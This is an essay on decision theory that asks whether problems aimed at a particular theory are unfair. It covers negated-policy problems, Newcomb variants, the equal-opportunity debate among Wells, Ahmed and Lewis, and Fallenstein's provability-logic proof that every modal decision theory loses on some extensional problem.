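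*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, a forum post about a theory that learns from experience, makes the same point with two boxes. Omega predicts which box your decision theory would take and puts $1,000 in the other. One of the boxes is shiny, and you would pay $10 to own it. You reason that the money will be in the other box whatever you do, so you take the shiny one. Followers of other theories can work out that you would do this, so they take the plain box and get $1,000. Any two people who take the same box get the same result, yet the post describes the problem as intuitively unfair.

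Requiring accurate beliefs doesn't exclude this case either. You know Omega's rule, you correctly expect to find no money, and you may even know that the $1,000 is in the plain box.

This result conflicts with an argument for the decision-determined standard. Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria who knows the average payoff of each possible decision in any decision-determined problem. These payoffs are the same for all agents, and Gloria chooses the decision with the highest average payoff, so no other agent can do better on average. Yudkowsky similarly claims that no agent can beat CDT on action-determined problems.

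Both claims assume that the agent can know what each option pays before choosing, but Gloria can't know this in a negated-policy problem aimed at her. If her table showed $1 for red and $2 for green, she would press green, but then the setter's rule would put the $1 on green and her table would be wrong. A table with the prizes swapped fails in the same way. Gloria is unbeatable where she has a correct table, but a problem being decision-determined doesn't guarantee that she can have one. CDT has the same difficulty when such a problem is aimed at it. Its followers may have an opinion about where the larger prize is, but the setter can calculate what CDT will recommend given that opinion and put the larger prize on the other button.

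### Banning problems that name or simulate a theory

Banning problems whose description names a decision theory would not be enough, because a description can single out a theory without naming it. The description of the buttons names T, but it could instead include a program that carries out T's calculations, with the title deleted and the variables renamed. A description can also refer to a particular agent. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine having a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishing anyone who takes the same action as the copy. The rule mentions no theory, but Fiona always loses and followers of other theories might win. The variant by drnickbone, with simulated agents from the future, doesn't name a theory either.

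So perhaps the ban should cover what the setter computes. One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* suggested calling a problem unfair if it involves simulating a particular decision theory rather than a particular agent, but noted that we can't always tell whether a computation amounts to simulating TDT.

Rice's theorem, a standard result about computer programs, makes this difficulty precise, though applying it to fairness is the author's own argument. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Gives T's answer to every decision problem" is such a property.

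To see why, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program gives T's answers. Take any program M and write a new program that runs M until it stops, ignores the result, and then answers whatever problem it received as T would. The new program gives all of T's answers if M stops, and never answers if M runs forever. Running the checker on the new program would therefore determine whether M ever stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every M.

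A checker would still have to solve Turing's problem even if we limited it to programs that always give an answer, on the grounds that a setter has to fill the boxes. We can number all the decision problems and write a program that responds to problem number *n* by running M for *n* steps. If M hasn't stopped by then, the program gives T's answer, and otherwise it gives a different one. This program always answers, and it agrees with T on every problem only if M never stops, so checking for that agreement means determining whether M ever stops.

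The setter's answer to the problem at hand is much easier to check, because we can run both the setter's program and T and compare their answers. But agreement on one problem shows very little. A setter who always puts the smaller prize on the red button, without consulting any theory, agrees with T whenever T recommends red. If T's followers then lose money, the fault may well lie in T.

However, Rice's theorem doesn't prevent us from recognising a simulation of T in particular cases, and a definition can be precise even if nobody can apply it in every case. Someone who only wants to say what fairness is could accept that some problems will be impossible to classify.

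But it is also hard to say what the ban should cover. If it covers every simulation of T, it excludes Newcomb's problem whenever a follower of T is choosing and the being makes its forecast by simulating the chooser. The ban could instead cover only simulations of T that take place regardless of who is choosing. But when a follower of T is choosing, a setter who simulates the chooser and a setter who always simulates T both run T and fill the boxes according to the result. They differ only in how they would treat someone else. So the negated-policy problem seems unfair because of how T's followers fare compared with other people.

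### Replacing the named theory with whoever is choosing

If the complaint is unequal treatment, we can try treating everyone equally. Instead of running T, the setter predicts which option the person in the room will choose and puts the smaller prize there. This is a version of Death in Damascus, a problem that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous in 1978.

In the story, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, where Death is waiting, because Death's appointment book already listed Aleppo. Yudkowsky and Soares turn this into a decision problem in which Death predicts people perfectly, survival is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing costs $1,000.

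| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Agent flees to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Only the top left and bottom right cells occur. Every deterministic agent dies, whatever theory it follows, so the lost million is not evidence against any of these theories.

The theories still differ in smaller ways. An FDT agent accepts that Death will be wherever it goes, so it stays in Damascus and saves $1,000. A CDT agent has trouble settling on a choice. If it expects to stay, it expects Death there and would rather flee, but once it expects to flee, it would rather stay.

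The philosopher James Joyce proposes that the agent should adjust its beliefs until neither option looks better. Let *p* be its probability of staying, which is also its probability that Death will be in Damascus. CDT treats Death's location as independent of the choice, so staying is worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 and fleeing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 − $1,000. These are equal when *p* is 50.05%. The agent then chooses with those odds, using a source of apparent randomness that Death can predict. It still dies, and 49.95% of the time it also pays for the journey, which costs it about $500 on average.

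Yudkowsky and Soares then offer the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict the toss, so an agent that lets the coin decide has a 50% chance of surviving. The CDT agent refuses because it calculates that its existing plan is already worth $499,500, exactly what it expects from tossing the coin. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $500,500, but their stated payoffs yield $499,500.) They think it is plainly irrational to refuse to pay a dollar for an even chance of surviving, especially when the agent knows it is certain to die without the coin.

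The repair helps by removing a loss that depended only on whom the setter had targeted. The remaining differences come from how each theory reasons about a predictor that treats everyone the same way. The post on asymptotic decision theory makes the same change to its shiny-box problem. Everyone now gets either $10 or nothing, and no theory's followers can collect the $1,000 by outguessing a rule aimed at someone else.

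But the repair replaces the original problem with a different one. The original prizes were fixed without reference to the chooser, while the new version needs a forecast of the chooser, so it is no longer action-determined. The original also had a larger prize that someone could win, which no deterministic agent can win in the new version. People who chose the $2 button in the original got more money than T's followers, and we can't learn whether they chose better by changing the rules.

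The same substitution can reverse a ranking. In drnickbone's first problem, Omega simulates a TDT agent, and CDT agents win $1,000 more than TDT agents. If Omega instead simulates whoever is choosing, the problem becomes Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, in which TDT agents win $999,000 more than CDT agents. In the ten-box problem, the substitution leaves everyone with at most a 10% chance of winning. An agent that picks each box with equal probability reaches that limit, so there is now a best possible policy, which T can recommend.

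It isn't always clear where to make the substitution. When Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, for example, it isn't clear whether the chooser should replace one of them or both. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should compare Fiona's result in a game of "act differently from Fiona" with a CDT agent's result in a game of "act differently from the CDT agent". But they don't know how to find the matching game in a principled way for every problem, or whether one always exists. The substitution also requires finding T in the setter's program, and Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can do this reliably for every program.

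### Attempts at a formal definition

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this gap. They write that "No one decision theory outperforms all others in all settings", and their hope for fair problems holds only "if a satisfactory notion of 'fairness' can be formalized".

The post on asymptotic decision theory later proposed a fairness condition called "regret-free", which classifies the original shiny-box problem as unfair and the repaired one as fair. However, the post concludes that the condition is inadequate for general use, because other theories can still systematically lose on problems that satisfy it.

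Another forum writer, who had found no formal definition of fairness in the literature, proposed one that treats a predictor as another player in a game. The rules are fair if they set everyone's payoffs using no information about the players except their actions. A player is fair if it bases its choice only on its probabilities for what fair players would do in fair games. A problem is fair if the rules are fair and so is every player except possibly the one whose choice we are judging.

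This definition gives sensible results in several cases. Newcomb's problem is fair, even if the predictor has a small chance of error, because the predictor responds only to what it expects the chooser to do. The problem is unfair if the predictor instead fills the box for people who consciously endorse one-boxing, even if they misunderstand the instructions and take both. The definition is also meant to exclude indirect prejudice. For example, one player might cooperate only with blue-eyed opponents, and a second only with opponents the first would cooperate with. The second player never checks eye colour, but it is excluded because the behaviour it responds to is in an unfair game.

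Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, this definition allows a player to consider what its opponent would do in other games, provided those games are fair. For example, a player in a prisoner's dilemma could refuse to cooperate with an opponent who would cooperate even with a player that always defects.

The writer pointed out serious problems with the proposal. It defines fair players in terms of other fair players, which could lead to an infinite regress. Ranking players by complexity, and letting each consider only simpler ones, would stop the regress but might exclude players worth studying. The definition also doesn't fully specify where a player's probabilities come from, so someone could build the prejudice against brown eyes into them.

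Even without these problems, the definition appears to admit the negated-policy problem. The setter can be a player who predicts what a follower of T would do in this game and puts the larger prize elsewhere. This meets the definition's requirement that the prediction be about a fair player in a fair game, and the definition does not require that the prediction be about the actual player.

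## When two agents face the same problem

A person can end up richer than others without choosing better if they had better options. A decision theory's losses therefore count against it only if followers of the rival theory faced the same problem. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether one-boxers and two-boxers face the same problem in Newcomb's case. Their arguments are also relevant to negated-policy problems.

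### Why one-boxers end up richer

One-boxers sometimes taunt two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" David Lewis, a two-boxer, replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million", because the opaque box was already empty when the two-boxers chose. Lewis drew this lesson from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had argued in 1978 that irrational people will get rich if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality.

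In 1999, Joyce framed the defence in terms of options, arguing that the predictor gives one-boxers better options than two-boxers. Nearly every one-boxer chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and takes the smaller amount, while nearly every two-boxer chooses between nothing and $1,000 and takes the larger.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), supports this defence with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the million is there only if an observer judged that the person has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually makes $1,000. Blue leaves $1,000 behind each time, and Green could not have done better. Even EDT tells people who know their own eye colour to take both boxes, so the fact that Blue makes more money is not a reason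 to take one. Wells thinks the same is true of Newcomb's problem if the predictor scans people's brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the cases are alike. They argue that Newcomb's problem punishes two-boxers, not rational agents, since any agent who predictably takes one box gets the million. They add that "this problem rewards irrationality" is a good explanation of a theory's success only if we have another reason to think the theory is bad. We have one for alphabetical decision theory, which gives bad advice in most other problems. But whether one-boxing is irrational is the question in dispute.

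Because of this second point, two-boxers can't show that one-boxing is a mistake just by explaining why one-boxers are richer. The explanation may still be enough to defend two-boxing, since that only requires showing that the difference in wealth could have another cause.

The first point depends on how the predictor works. If it runs an accurate model of the agent, an agent that would take one box gets the million, whereas no choice Green could make would change what the observer sees. But suppose the predictor looks for a brain property that is merely common among one-boxers, as the lesion is common among people who love smoking. Someone who lacks the property and takes one box will find it empty, and FDT's reasoning about the lesion implies that this person should take both boxes.

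Another objection to the first point is that it would make negated-policy problems fair. In the red and green button problem, T recommends red and the setter puts the larger prize on green. Someone could say that this problem punishes people who press red, not followers of T, and that anyone can get the $2 by pressing green.

Arif Ahmed attacks what he calls the "opportunity defence" of two-boxing from another direction. He compares Newcomb's problem with a kind of case the philosopher Harry Frankfurt invented, in which someone freely decides to do something, but a hidden controller would have stepped in if they were about to decide otherwise. Frankfurt meant that the person in these cases couldn't have done anything else. Ahmed argues that anyone who uses the opportunity defence has to say that certain opportunities were open to the person after all.

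### Lewis's standoff

Lewis hoped to show that one-boxers, too, must accept Gibbard and Harper's moral. He imagined a predictor that changes sides and leaves the million whenever it expects the agent to make the choice that EDT calls irrational. The agent knows this policy and trusts the forecast. Lewis found that no such problem is possible, whatever EDT recommends:

- If EDT rejects taking one box, then taking one box is evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it.
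- If EDT rejects taking both boxes, then taking both is evidence of a million, so EDT recommends that.
- If EDT is indifferent, the predictor never leaves a million. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more, so EDT isn't indifferent.

EDT values an act by what it is evidence for, so a convincing promise to reward an act makes it rational according to EDT. Two-boxers can know in advance that the predictor has rewarded the choice they consider irrational, but one-boxers can't. Lewis regretfully concluded that the dispute was a standoff.

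His argument doesn't rule out a negated-policy problem aimed at EDT, because the rule in Skalse's problem depends on what the theory permits, not on a prediction of what the person will choose. An agent that is certain it follows EDT reasons that if it takes the opaque box, EDT must permit this, so the box must be empty. It therefore takes the $1,000 from the transparent box. This involves no contradiction, because only people who don't follow EDT get the $2,000 in the opaque box.

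Lewis considered a similar reply to his own argument and rejected it. He thought that someone who is still deliberating can't already be certain of doing what EDT recommends. If he is right, the reasoning above wrongly assumes that an agent still deliberating about Skalse's problem can be certain it will follow EDT.

### Whether the taunt begs the question

We could try to settle the standoff with a test that both sides accept. Comparing people's earnings shows how well they chose only if their circumstances were the same, apart from their choices and whatever those choices made a difference to. The comparison between Blue and Green fails this test because their eyes are different colours, and neither can make a difference to the colour of their own eyes.

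But to apply the test to Newcomb's problem, we have to know whether a choice makes a difference to what is in the opaque box. The choice is evidence of what is in the box but doesn't cause it, so the comparison is fair if being evidence counts as making a difference, and unfair if only causing does. So the taunt refutes CDT only if we have already rejected CDT's account of making a difference. Defenders of CDT would be arguing in the same kind of circle if they said that rational choice is about making a difference and assumed that this means causing something.

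Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden proposed a case in 2016 to break the deadlock. A perfect predictor fills three crates according to which one it expects the agent to choose. People who choose crate A get $1,000,000, and those who choose crate C get nothing. Yet a self-aware follower of CDT seems bound to choose C. Crate B never pays less than A, and it pays more if the predictor expected A, so the agent rules out A. Having ruled out A, the agent is sure that the predictor didn't expect it. Crate C then never pays less than B, and it pays more if the predictor expected B, so the agent rules out B too.

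In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers can at least say that one-boxing would have left them $1,000 poorer. People who choose C can't say that another choice would have left them poorer, because all three of their crates were empty. Hare and Hedden concluded that CDT had lost, but a tie between the options is enough for CDT's defence. If nobody who chose C could have caused themselves to get more, their poverty shows that they chose badly only if we accept a view of choice that CDT rejects.

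In *Riches and Rationality* (2021), Gallow has a two-boxer answer the taunt by arguing that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, not the wealth they end up with. This seems a reasonable measure in Bluecomb, where nobody would give Blue credit for the million. But one-boxers in Newcomb's problem can claim to have created their million if their choice counts as affecting what is in the box, so the measure will not persuade anyone who doesn't already favor CDT.

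### A case with equal opportunities

Wells looked for a problem in which everyone has the same opportunities but EDT and CDT still recommend different choices. A box holds either a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and a fair coin toss has already determined which. The agent can pay $3,000 for the box or take it for free. With nothing else added, paying loses $2,000 on average and taking it for free gains $1,000, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking it for free.

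Wells then adds a predictor and a light. After the coin toss, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box and sets the light as follows.

| | Predictor expects the agent to take it for free | Predictor expects the agent to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Box holds the cheque | light on | on or off at random |
| Box holds the bill | on or off at random | light off |

The agent may look at the light at no cost before choosing. To choose without looking, it must pay a fee of $2,000.

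Suppose the predictor is perfect, the light is on, and the agent pays for the box. The predictor must have predicted this, and given that prediction, the light comes on only if the box holds the cheque. The agent therefore gains $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000 for certain. If the agent takes the box for free instead, the chance of a cheque is only two-thirds, because the light always comes on for a cheque but comes on half the time for a bill. The expected gain is then ⅔ × $6,000 − ⅓ × $4,000, or about $2,667. The same reasoning gives the values when the light is off.

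| EDT's expected value | Pay for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

EDT therefore recommends paying for the box whatever the light shows. Eva, who follows EDT and knows it, can foresee this, and before she looks, she expects to lose $2,000 on average by paying for the box. So she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, which loses her $1,000 on average. Casey follows CDT and sees no reason to pay for a box she can have for free, whatever is in it. She looks at the light, takes the box and gains $1,000 on average. The two theories give the same advice if the predictor is only 99% reliable.

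A coin decides what is in the box before the predictor acts, so Eva can't say that Casey had better opportunities. Wells concludes that Eva is poorer because EDT gives bad advice.

One objection is that Eva loses money only because she can't commit herself in advance. If she could give her instructions to someone who was certain to follow them, EDT would recommend looking and then taking the box for free, and she would do as well as Casey. Wells replies that Casey can't commit herself either, so Eva's inability to do so can't explain why Casey does better. An agent that can commit itself also faces a different decision problem, because it has an extra option.

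Wells's reply seems right as a defence of the comparison between Eva and Casey. But EDT's failure here doesn't show that CDT is the better general theory, because an agent that chooses policies also avoids the loss. The coin makes a cheque and a bill equally likely whatever the agent's policy, so paying for the box always wastes $3,000. An agent that chose its policy before seeing the light would take the box for free in either case, without needing to commit itself.

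Ahmed defended EDT in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which EDT's followers end up poorer than CDT's despite having the same opportunities. He argues that Wells's example could stand for any of four decision problems. EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in all four, though they typically have better opportunities. He also claims that in another case, opportunities are equal and CDT's followers do worse.

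In Wells's example, which theory's followers do better depends on where we start the problem. The second table gives their earnings if everyone has to look at the light and we compare only people who see it in the same state. EDT's followers pay for the box, CDT's followers take it for free, and EDT's followers do $333 better whether the light is on or off. But if we average over both cases, EDT's followers lose $2,000 and CDT's gain $1,000, because the light comes on for three-quarters of CDT's followers and only a quarter of EDT's.

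Among people who see the light on, all of EDT's followers have a cheque in the box, compared with two-thirds of CDT's. Among those who see it off, a third of EDT's followers have a cheque and none of CDT's do. So the two groups have equal opportunities only if the problem starts before they see the light. This doesn't help Eva, who pays her fee before she sees it. But it means we can't say whether two people had equal opportunities without saying when their problem began.

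Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes another multi-stage case in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. His conclusion is more modest than Wells's: for almost any two theories, there is a case in which one does better on average, so the higher returns of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem don't show much.

### When the boxes are the same for everyone

Joyce's defence doesn't work in Skalse's problem. If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers have the same choice between $1,000 and $2,000 as followers of its rival, YDT, so they can't say that nobody offered them the $2,000.

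Skalse's problem also meets Wells's requirement of equal opportunity, and it has a version aimed at each decision theory, including CDT. If equal opportunity were enough to turn a difference in wealth into a refutation, these versions would refute every theory, so equal opportunity can't be enough.

Wells argues that bad advice is the best explanation of why Eva is poorer than Casey, and equal opportunity rules out one competing explanation. In Skalse's problem, another explanation remains. XDT's followers are poorer because the setter found out what XDT permits and then put the larger prize elsewhere. We would expect them to be poorer even if XDT gave excellent advice.

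### Three kinds of sameness

A defender of XDT might instead argue that the two agents don't face the same problem, even though they see the same boxes with the same contents. Skalse thinks this could work, but only with an account of what makes two problems the same. He distinguishes three kinds of equivalence:

- Two situations are physically equivalent if they have the same possible states and actions, and the actions have the same consequences with the same utilities.
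- They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe exactly the same things before they choose.
- They are epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

Physical, experiential and epistemic equivalence usually go together, because people in identical surroundings usually see the same things and draw the same conclusions. In Skalse's problem, the two agents' situations are physically and experientially equivalent but not epistemically equivalent. Suppose XDT permits only the transparent box, and both agents know which theory they follow. The XDT agent thinks that if it takes the opaque box, XDT must permit this, so the box must be empty. The YDT agent can't infer from its own choice what XDT permits, so it can expect to find $2,000 in the opaque box.

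If facing the same problem requires epistemic equivalence, Skalse's counterexample fails. The YDT agent earned more, but in a different problem, so XDT hasn't done worse than a rival in any problem they both faced.

This defence has a serious drawback, because it would stop us from using Newcomb's problem to compare EDT and CDT for agents who know themselves well. Suppose an EDT agent and a CDT agent face Newcomb's problem, and each knows which theory it follows. The EDT agent can predict that it will take one box, so it infers that the opaque box is probably full. The CDT agent predicts that it will take both, so it infers that the opaque box is probably empty. They have different beliefs when they choose, so by this standard they aren't facing the same problem either. They could be facing the same problem if neither could predict its own choice, but the comparison would then cover only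 agents who don't know themselves well.

Taken literally, the epistemic standard would rule out even more. An agent that knows it follows CDT and one that knows it follows EDT disagree about the proposition "I follow CDT", so they never agree on every probability, even when deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If we counted only beliefs that matter to the payoff, the umbrella case would meet the standard, because both agents can agree about the chance of rain. But in Newcomb's problem, beliefs about what is in the opaque box matter to the payoff.

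The epistemic standard would also exclude Wells's case. Before they look at the light, Eva and Casey agree that the box is equally likely to hold a cheque or a bill. But Eva, unlike Casey, expects to pay for the box if she looks, so only she thinks the fee is worth paying. The standard would therefore exclude both the best-known case in which EDT's followers do better than CDT's and Wells's case, in which they do worse.

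### What another agent would get

Skalse also considers the view that XDT gives its followers the right advice, even though YDT's followers earn more. If YDT's followers are also right to take the opaque box, then what is rational for a person depends on which theory they follow. Skalse doesn't see how to make this idea precise, and suspects it amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

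*Third-person counterfactuals*, a forum post by Benja Fallenstein, distinguishes two kinds of counterfactual. A first-person counterfactual is what you consider when you ask what would happen if you did X while deciding whether to do X. A third-person counterfactual is what you consider when you ask whether someone else should have done X. To judge someone else's choice, we can ask what another agent would have got in their place, or what the same agent would have got by acting differently. Fallenstein thinks that the question about another agent is easier to analyse, but that the question about the same agent seems to be what we really care about.

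The two questions have different answers in Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a game that pays less to anyone who acts like a copy of Fiona, the FDT agent. Suppose Fiona and her copy each press a red or a green button. Players get $1 for pressing the same button as the copy and $2 for pressing the other. If the copy presses red, someone else can get $2 by pressing green. But if Fiona had pressed green, her copy would have pressed green too, and she would still have got $1.

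That answer assumes the copy's choice would have changed along with Fiona's. A defender of CDT would say the copy had already pressed red, so Fiona would have got $2 by pressing green. The following table compares Fiona with a two-boxer who faces a perfect predictor.

| | Fiona | A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent gets | $1 | $1,000 |
| What another agent gets by choosing differently | $2 | $1,000,000 |
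| What this agent would get by choosing differently, if the copy or forecast stayed the same | $2 | $0 |
| What this agent would get by choosing differently, if the copy or forecast changed too | $1 | $1,000,000 |

If we compare them only with what another agent gets, Fiona and the two-boxer have both lost. The last row uses FDT's view of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. On that view only the two-boxer could have done better, so defenders of FDT can count the two-boxer's loss against CDT without counting Fiona's against FDT. The row above uses CDT's view, on which the two-boxer did as well as possible and Fiona missed out on a dollar. The test therefore excludes Fiona's game and keeps Newcomb's problem only for someone who already sides with FDT.

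But CDT has a problem by its own standard. In a game that punishes players for pressing the same button as a copy of a CDT agent, the CDT agent is always punished, because it always presses the same button as its copy. CDT then implies that the agent would have got more by pressing the other button.

*Third-person counterfactuals* gives a formal definition of what an agent would have got by acting differently, for agents and problems we can describe in a formal theory of arithmetic. An action leads to an outcome when we can prove that the outcome follows if the agent takes the action, and we can't prove that the agent doesn't take it. We need the second condition because, in logic, a conditional counts as true whenever its first half is false. If we could prove that Fiona doesn't press green, we could also prove "if Fiona presses green, she gets a million dollars".

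If Fiona and her copy are the same program, we can prove that each button would get her $1. By the definition, then, she couldn't have done better, unless we can also prove that she won't press a particular button, in which case the definition gives no answer for that button. It also gives no answer when we can't prove that an action leads to any one outcome. Fallenstein prefers no answer to a wrong one, but mentions a follow-up post with a case in which the definition gives an answer that seems wrong.

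## A proof in the logic of provability that every theory fails somewhere

In 2012, drnickbone argued informally that every decision theory fails on some fair problem. A proof requires defining "decision theory" and "decision problem" precisely enough to reason about all of them at once. Benja Fallenstein did this in 2014 using provability logic, which deals with what a formal theory can prove. Under these definitions, every decision theory has a problem in which agents that take the same action always get the same outcome, but a simple rival does better than the theory.

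### Reading the box

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so some sentences of PA are in effect about what a program does or about what PA itself can prove. Provability logic is the study of the second kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces it to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 and a later theorem by Martin Löb.

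Gödel-Löb logic (GL) adds one symbol, the box, to the ordinary logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The formula □φ means "PA proves φ". The symbol ⊤ stands for a trivial truth and ⊥ for a contradiction. So □⊥ means PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means PA is consistent.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as stated in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, no sufficiently strong mathematical theory can prove its own consistency. The theorem applies only to consistent theories, since an inconsistent theory can prove anything. Fallenstein's argument assumes that everything PA proves is true. On that assumption, ¬□⊥ is true but PA doesn't prove it.

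By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove "if PA proves φ, then φ", it can prove φ itself. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) applied this to programs that can read each other's code. The theorem implies that two programs will cooperate with each other if each cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will. Barasz and colleagues called programs whose behaviour depends in this way on what is provable "modal agents", and Fallenstein adapted the idea to decision problems.

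GL is easier to work with than PA. According to *A primer on provability logic*, GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence we get by replacing the formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic. So we can show that a formula is a theorem of GL by showing that PA proves all of these sentences.

### Agents and problems that refer to each other

Newcomb's problem can be written as a program that runs the agent's program twice, once to decide whether to fill the opaque box and once to find out which boxes the agent takes. The agent can have access to the text of the problem, but it can't run the problem to see what it would get, because the problem would run the agent, which would run the problem again, and so on forever. Instead, the agent can look for proofs about the problem.

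Fallenstein's definitions keep this difference between running something and proving things about it.

| Term | Formulas | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Modal agent | A₁, …, Aₘ | Aᵢ means that the agent takes action *i* |
| Modal universe | U₁, …, Uₙ | Uⱼ means that the agent gets its *j*-th best outcome |
| Modal decision problem | P₁(*a*), …, Pₙ(*a*) | a universe with a gap, *a*, for an agent |
| Modal decision theory | T₁(*u*), …, Tₘ(*u*) | an agent with a gap, *u*, for a universe |

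GL must prove that exactly one formula in each list is true, so an agent always takes one action and gets one outcome. Equally good outcomes share a place in the ranking. In a decision theory, *u* must also appear only inside boxes, so the theory can respond to what PA proves about its universe, but not directly to what happens there.

Suppose an agent can press a red button (action 1) or a green one (action 2), and red pays more. Then P₁(*a*) is *a*₁, since the agent gets the best outcome if and only if it presses red. Now consider a theory that recommends red if and only if the agent will not get the best outcome. Its follower would press red if and only if it didn't press red, which is impossible. A theory that recommends red if and only if the agent *will* get the best outcome doesn't determine what its follower does, since it only implies that the follower presses red if and only if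 it presses red.

With boxes, both theories give definite answers:

- "Press red if and only if PA does not prove that you will get the best outcome" makes A₁ equivalent to ¬□A₁. This is Gödel's famous sentence that is true if and only if PA doesn't prove it. GL shows that it is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA, so it is true and the agent presses red.
- "Press red if and only if PA proves that you will get the best outcome" makes A₁ equivalent to □A₁. PA can therefore prove "if PA proves A₁, then A₁", so by Löb's theorem it proves A₁, and the agent presses red.

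The fixed-point theorem guarantees that this always works. Boolos (2010), in *The fixed point theorem*, credits it to Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin, who discovered it independently. If a variable *p* appears in a formula φ(*p*) only inside boxes, then there is a formula H, not containing *p*, such that GL proves H ↔ φ(H), where ↔ means "if and only if". Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* notes that there is an explicit procedure for finding H. Any two solutions are provably equivalent, and the same is true when we solve for several formulas at once.

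We can now put any decision theory T into any decision problem P. The universe appears in T only inside boxes, so when we substitute P(*a*) for it, every occurrence of *a* is inside a box too. The fixed-point theorem then gives a list of formulas A such that GL proves A ↔ T(P(A)), where ↔ between two lists means that each formula in one is equivalent to the matching formula in the other. A is what T does in P, and P(A) is the outcome it gets. Because the solution is unique up to provable equivalence, each theory has exactly one result in each problem.

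### Fairness as a formula

Fallenstein counts a problem as fair if an agent's reward depends only on its actions and not on its source code. Such a problem is extensional, and the condition can be written as a formula:

(*a* ↔ *b*) → (P(*a*) ↔ P(*b*))

In words, if agents *a* and *b* take the same action, they get the same outcome. A problem is provably extensional if GL proves this formula with *a* and *b* left as variables, so that it holds for every pair of agents.

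The formula doesn't mention time or causes. So unlike the narrowest test of fairness, it counts Newcomb's problem as fair if the predictor predicts by running the agent, because everyone who takes the same boxes then gets the same amount.

A problem in this framework doesn't have to be extensional, even though GL lets us substitute one formula for another anywhere, even inside boxes, if it proves them equivalent. To substitute *b* for *a* in P using this rule, we need a proof that the two agents act alike. The fairness condition also covers agents that act alike when PA can't prove that they do, and the rule doesn't apply to them.

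Fallenstein's counterexample compares ⊤ with ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. Both are true, but PA proves only the first. To see how this could affect a payoff, suppose a problem gives a prize to an agent if and only if PA proves that the agent presses red. One agent presses red unconditionally, and another presses red if and only if PA is consistent. PA is consistent, so both press red. PA can prove that the first agent presses red, so that agent gets the prize. PA can't prove this about the second agent, because it would then have proved its own consistency, so the second agent gets nothing.

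For these two agents, the fairness condition is (⊤ ↔ ¬□⊥) → (□⊤ ↔ □¬□⊥). This reduces to ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥, which means that if PA is consistent, PA proves that it is. This is false by Gödel's theorem, and GL proves only true statements, so the problem is not provably extensional.

The trouble in this example is that *a* appears inside a box. If *a* appears only outside boxes, the outcome can depend on what the agent does but not on what PA can prove about it. The fairness condition is then a truth of ordinary logic, and GL proves all such truths.

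### Building the negated-policy problem

Let T be any modal decision theory with at least two actions and two levels of outcome. We want a problem that gives the second-best outcome to an agent that does what T does in that problem, and the best outcome to any other agent.

The first step is to write a payoff rule, F, for an arbitrary pair of agents, *a* and *b*. Agent *a* is in the room and must avoid matching *b*.

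- F₁(*a*, *b*) is ¬(*a* ↔ *b*), so *a* gets the best outcome if the two act differently.
- F₂(*a*, *b*) is *a* ↔ *b*, so *a* gets the second-best outcome if they act alike.
- The formula for any lower outcome is ⊥, so these outcomes never occur.

Next, we replace *b* with T's own action in the finished problem. Since T's universe appears in it only inside boxes, the fixed-point theorem gives a list B such that GL proves B ↔ T(F(B, B)). The problem is then P(*a*) = F(*a*, B).

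B is what T does in this problem. Filling the gap in P with B gives P(B) = F(B, B), so the equation for B becomes B ↔ T(P(B)). This condition defines T's action in P, and any other solution is provably equivalent to B.

The problem is also provably extensional. B may contain boxes, but it is a fixed list of formulas that doesn't mention *a*. The rule only compares *a* with B, so *a* never appears inside a box. Two agents that take the same action either both match B or both differ from it.

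T's followers match B and get the second-best outcome. A rival can get the best one by taking action 2 if B₁ is true (that is, if T takes action 1) and action 1 otherwise. The rival counts as a modal decision theory because its definition doesn't refer to its universe, so *u* never appears outside a box.

We can also describe B more directly. Since B always matches itself, GL proves that F₁(B, B) is false and F₂(B, B) is true. By the substitution rule, B is therefore equivalent to T(⊥, ⊤, ⊥, …, ⊥), which is what T does in a universe where it gets the second-best outcome whatever it does. So a setter can find the losing action by working out what T does when its choice makes no difference, and the problem rewards everyone who does something else.

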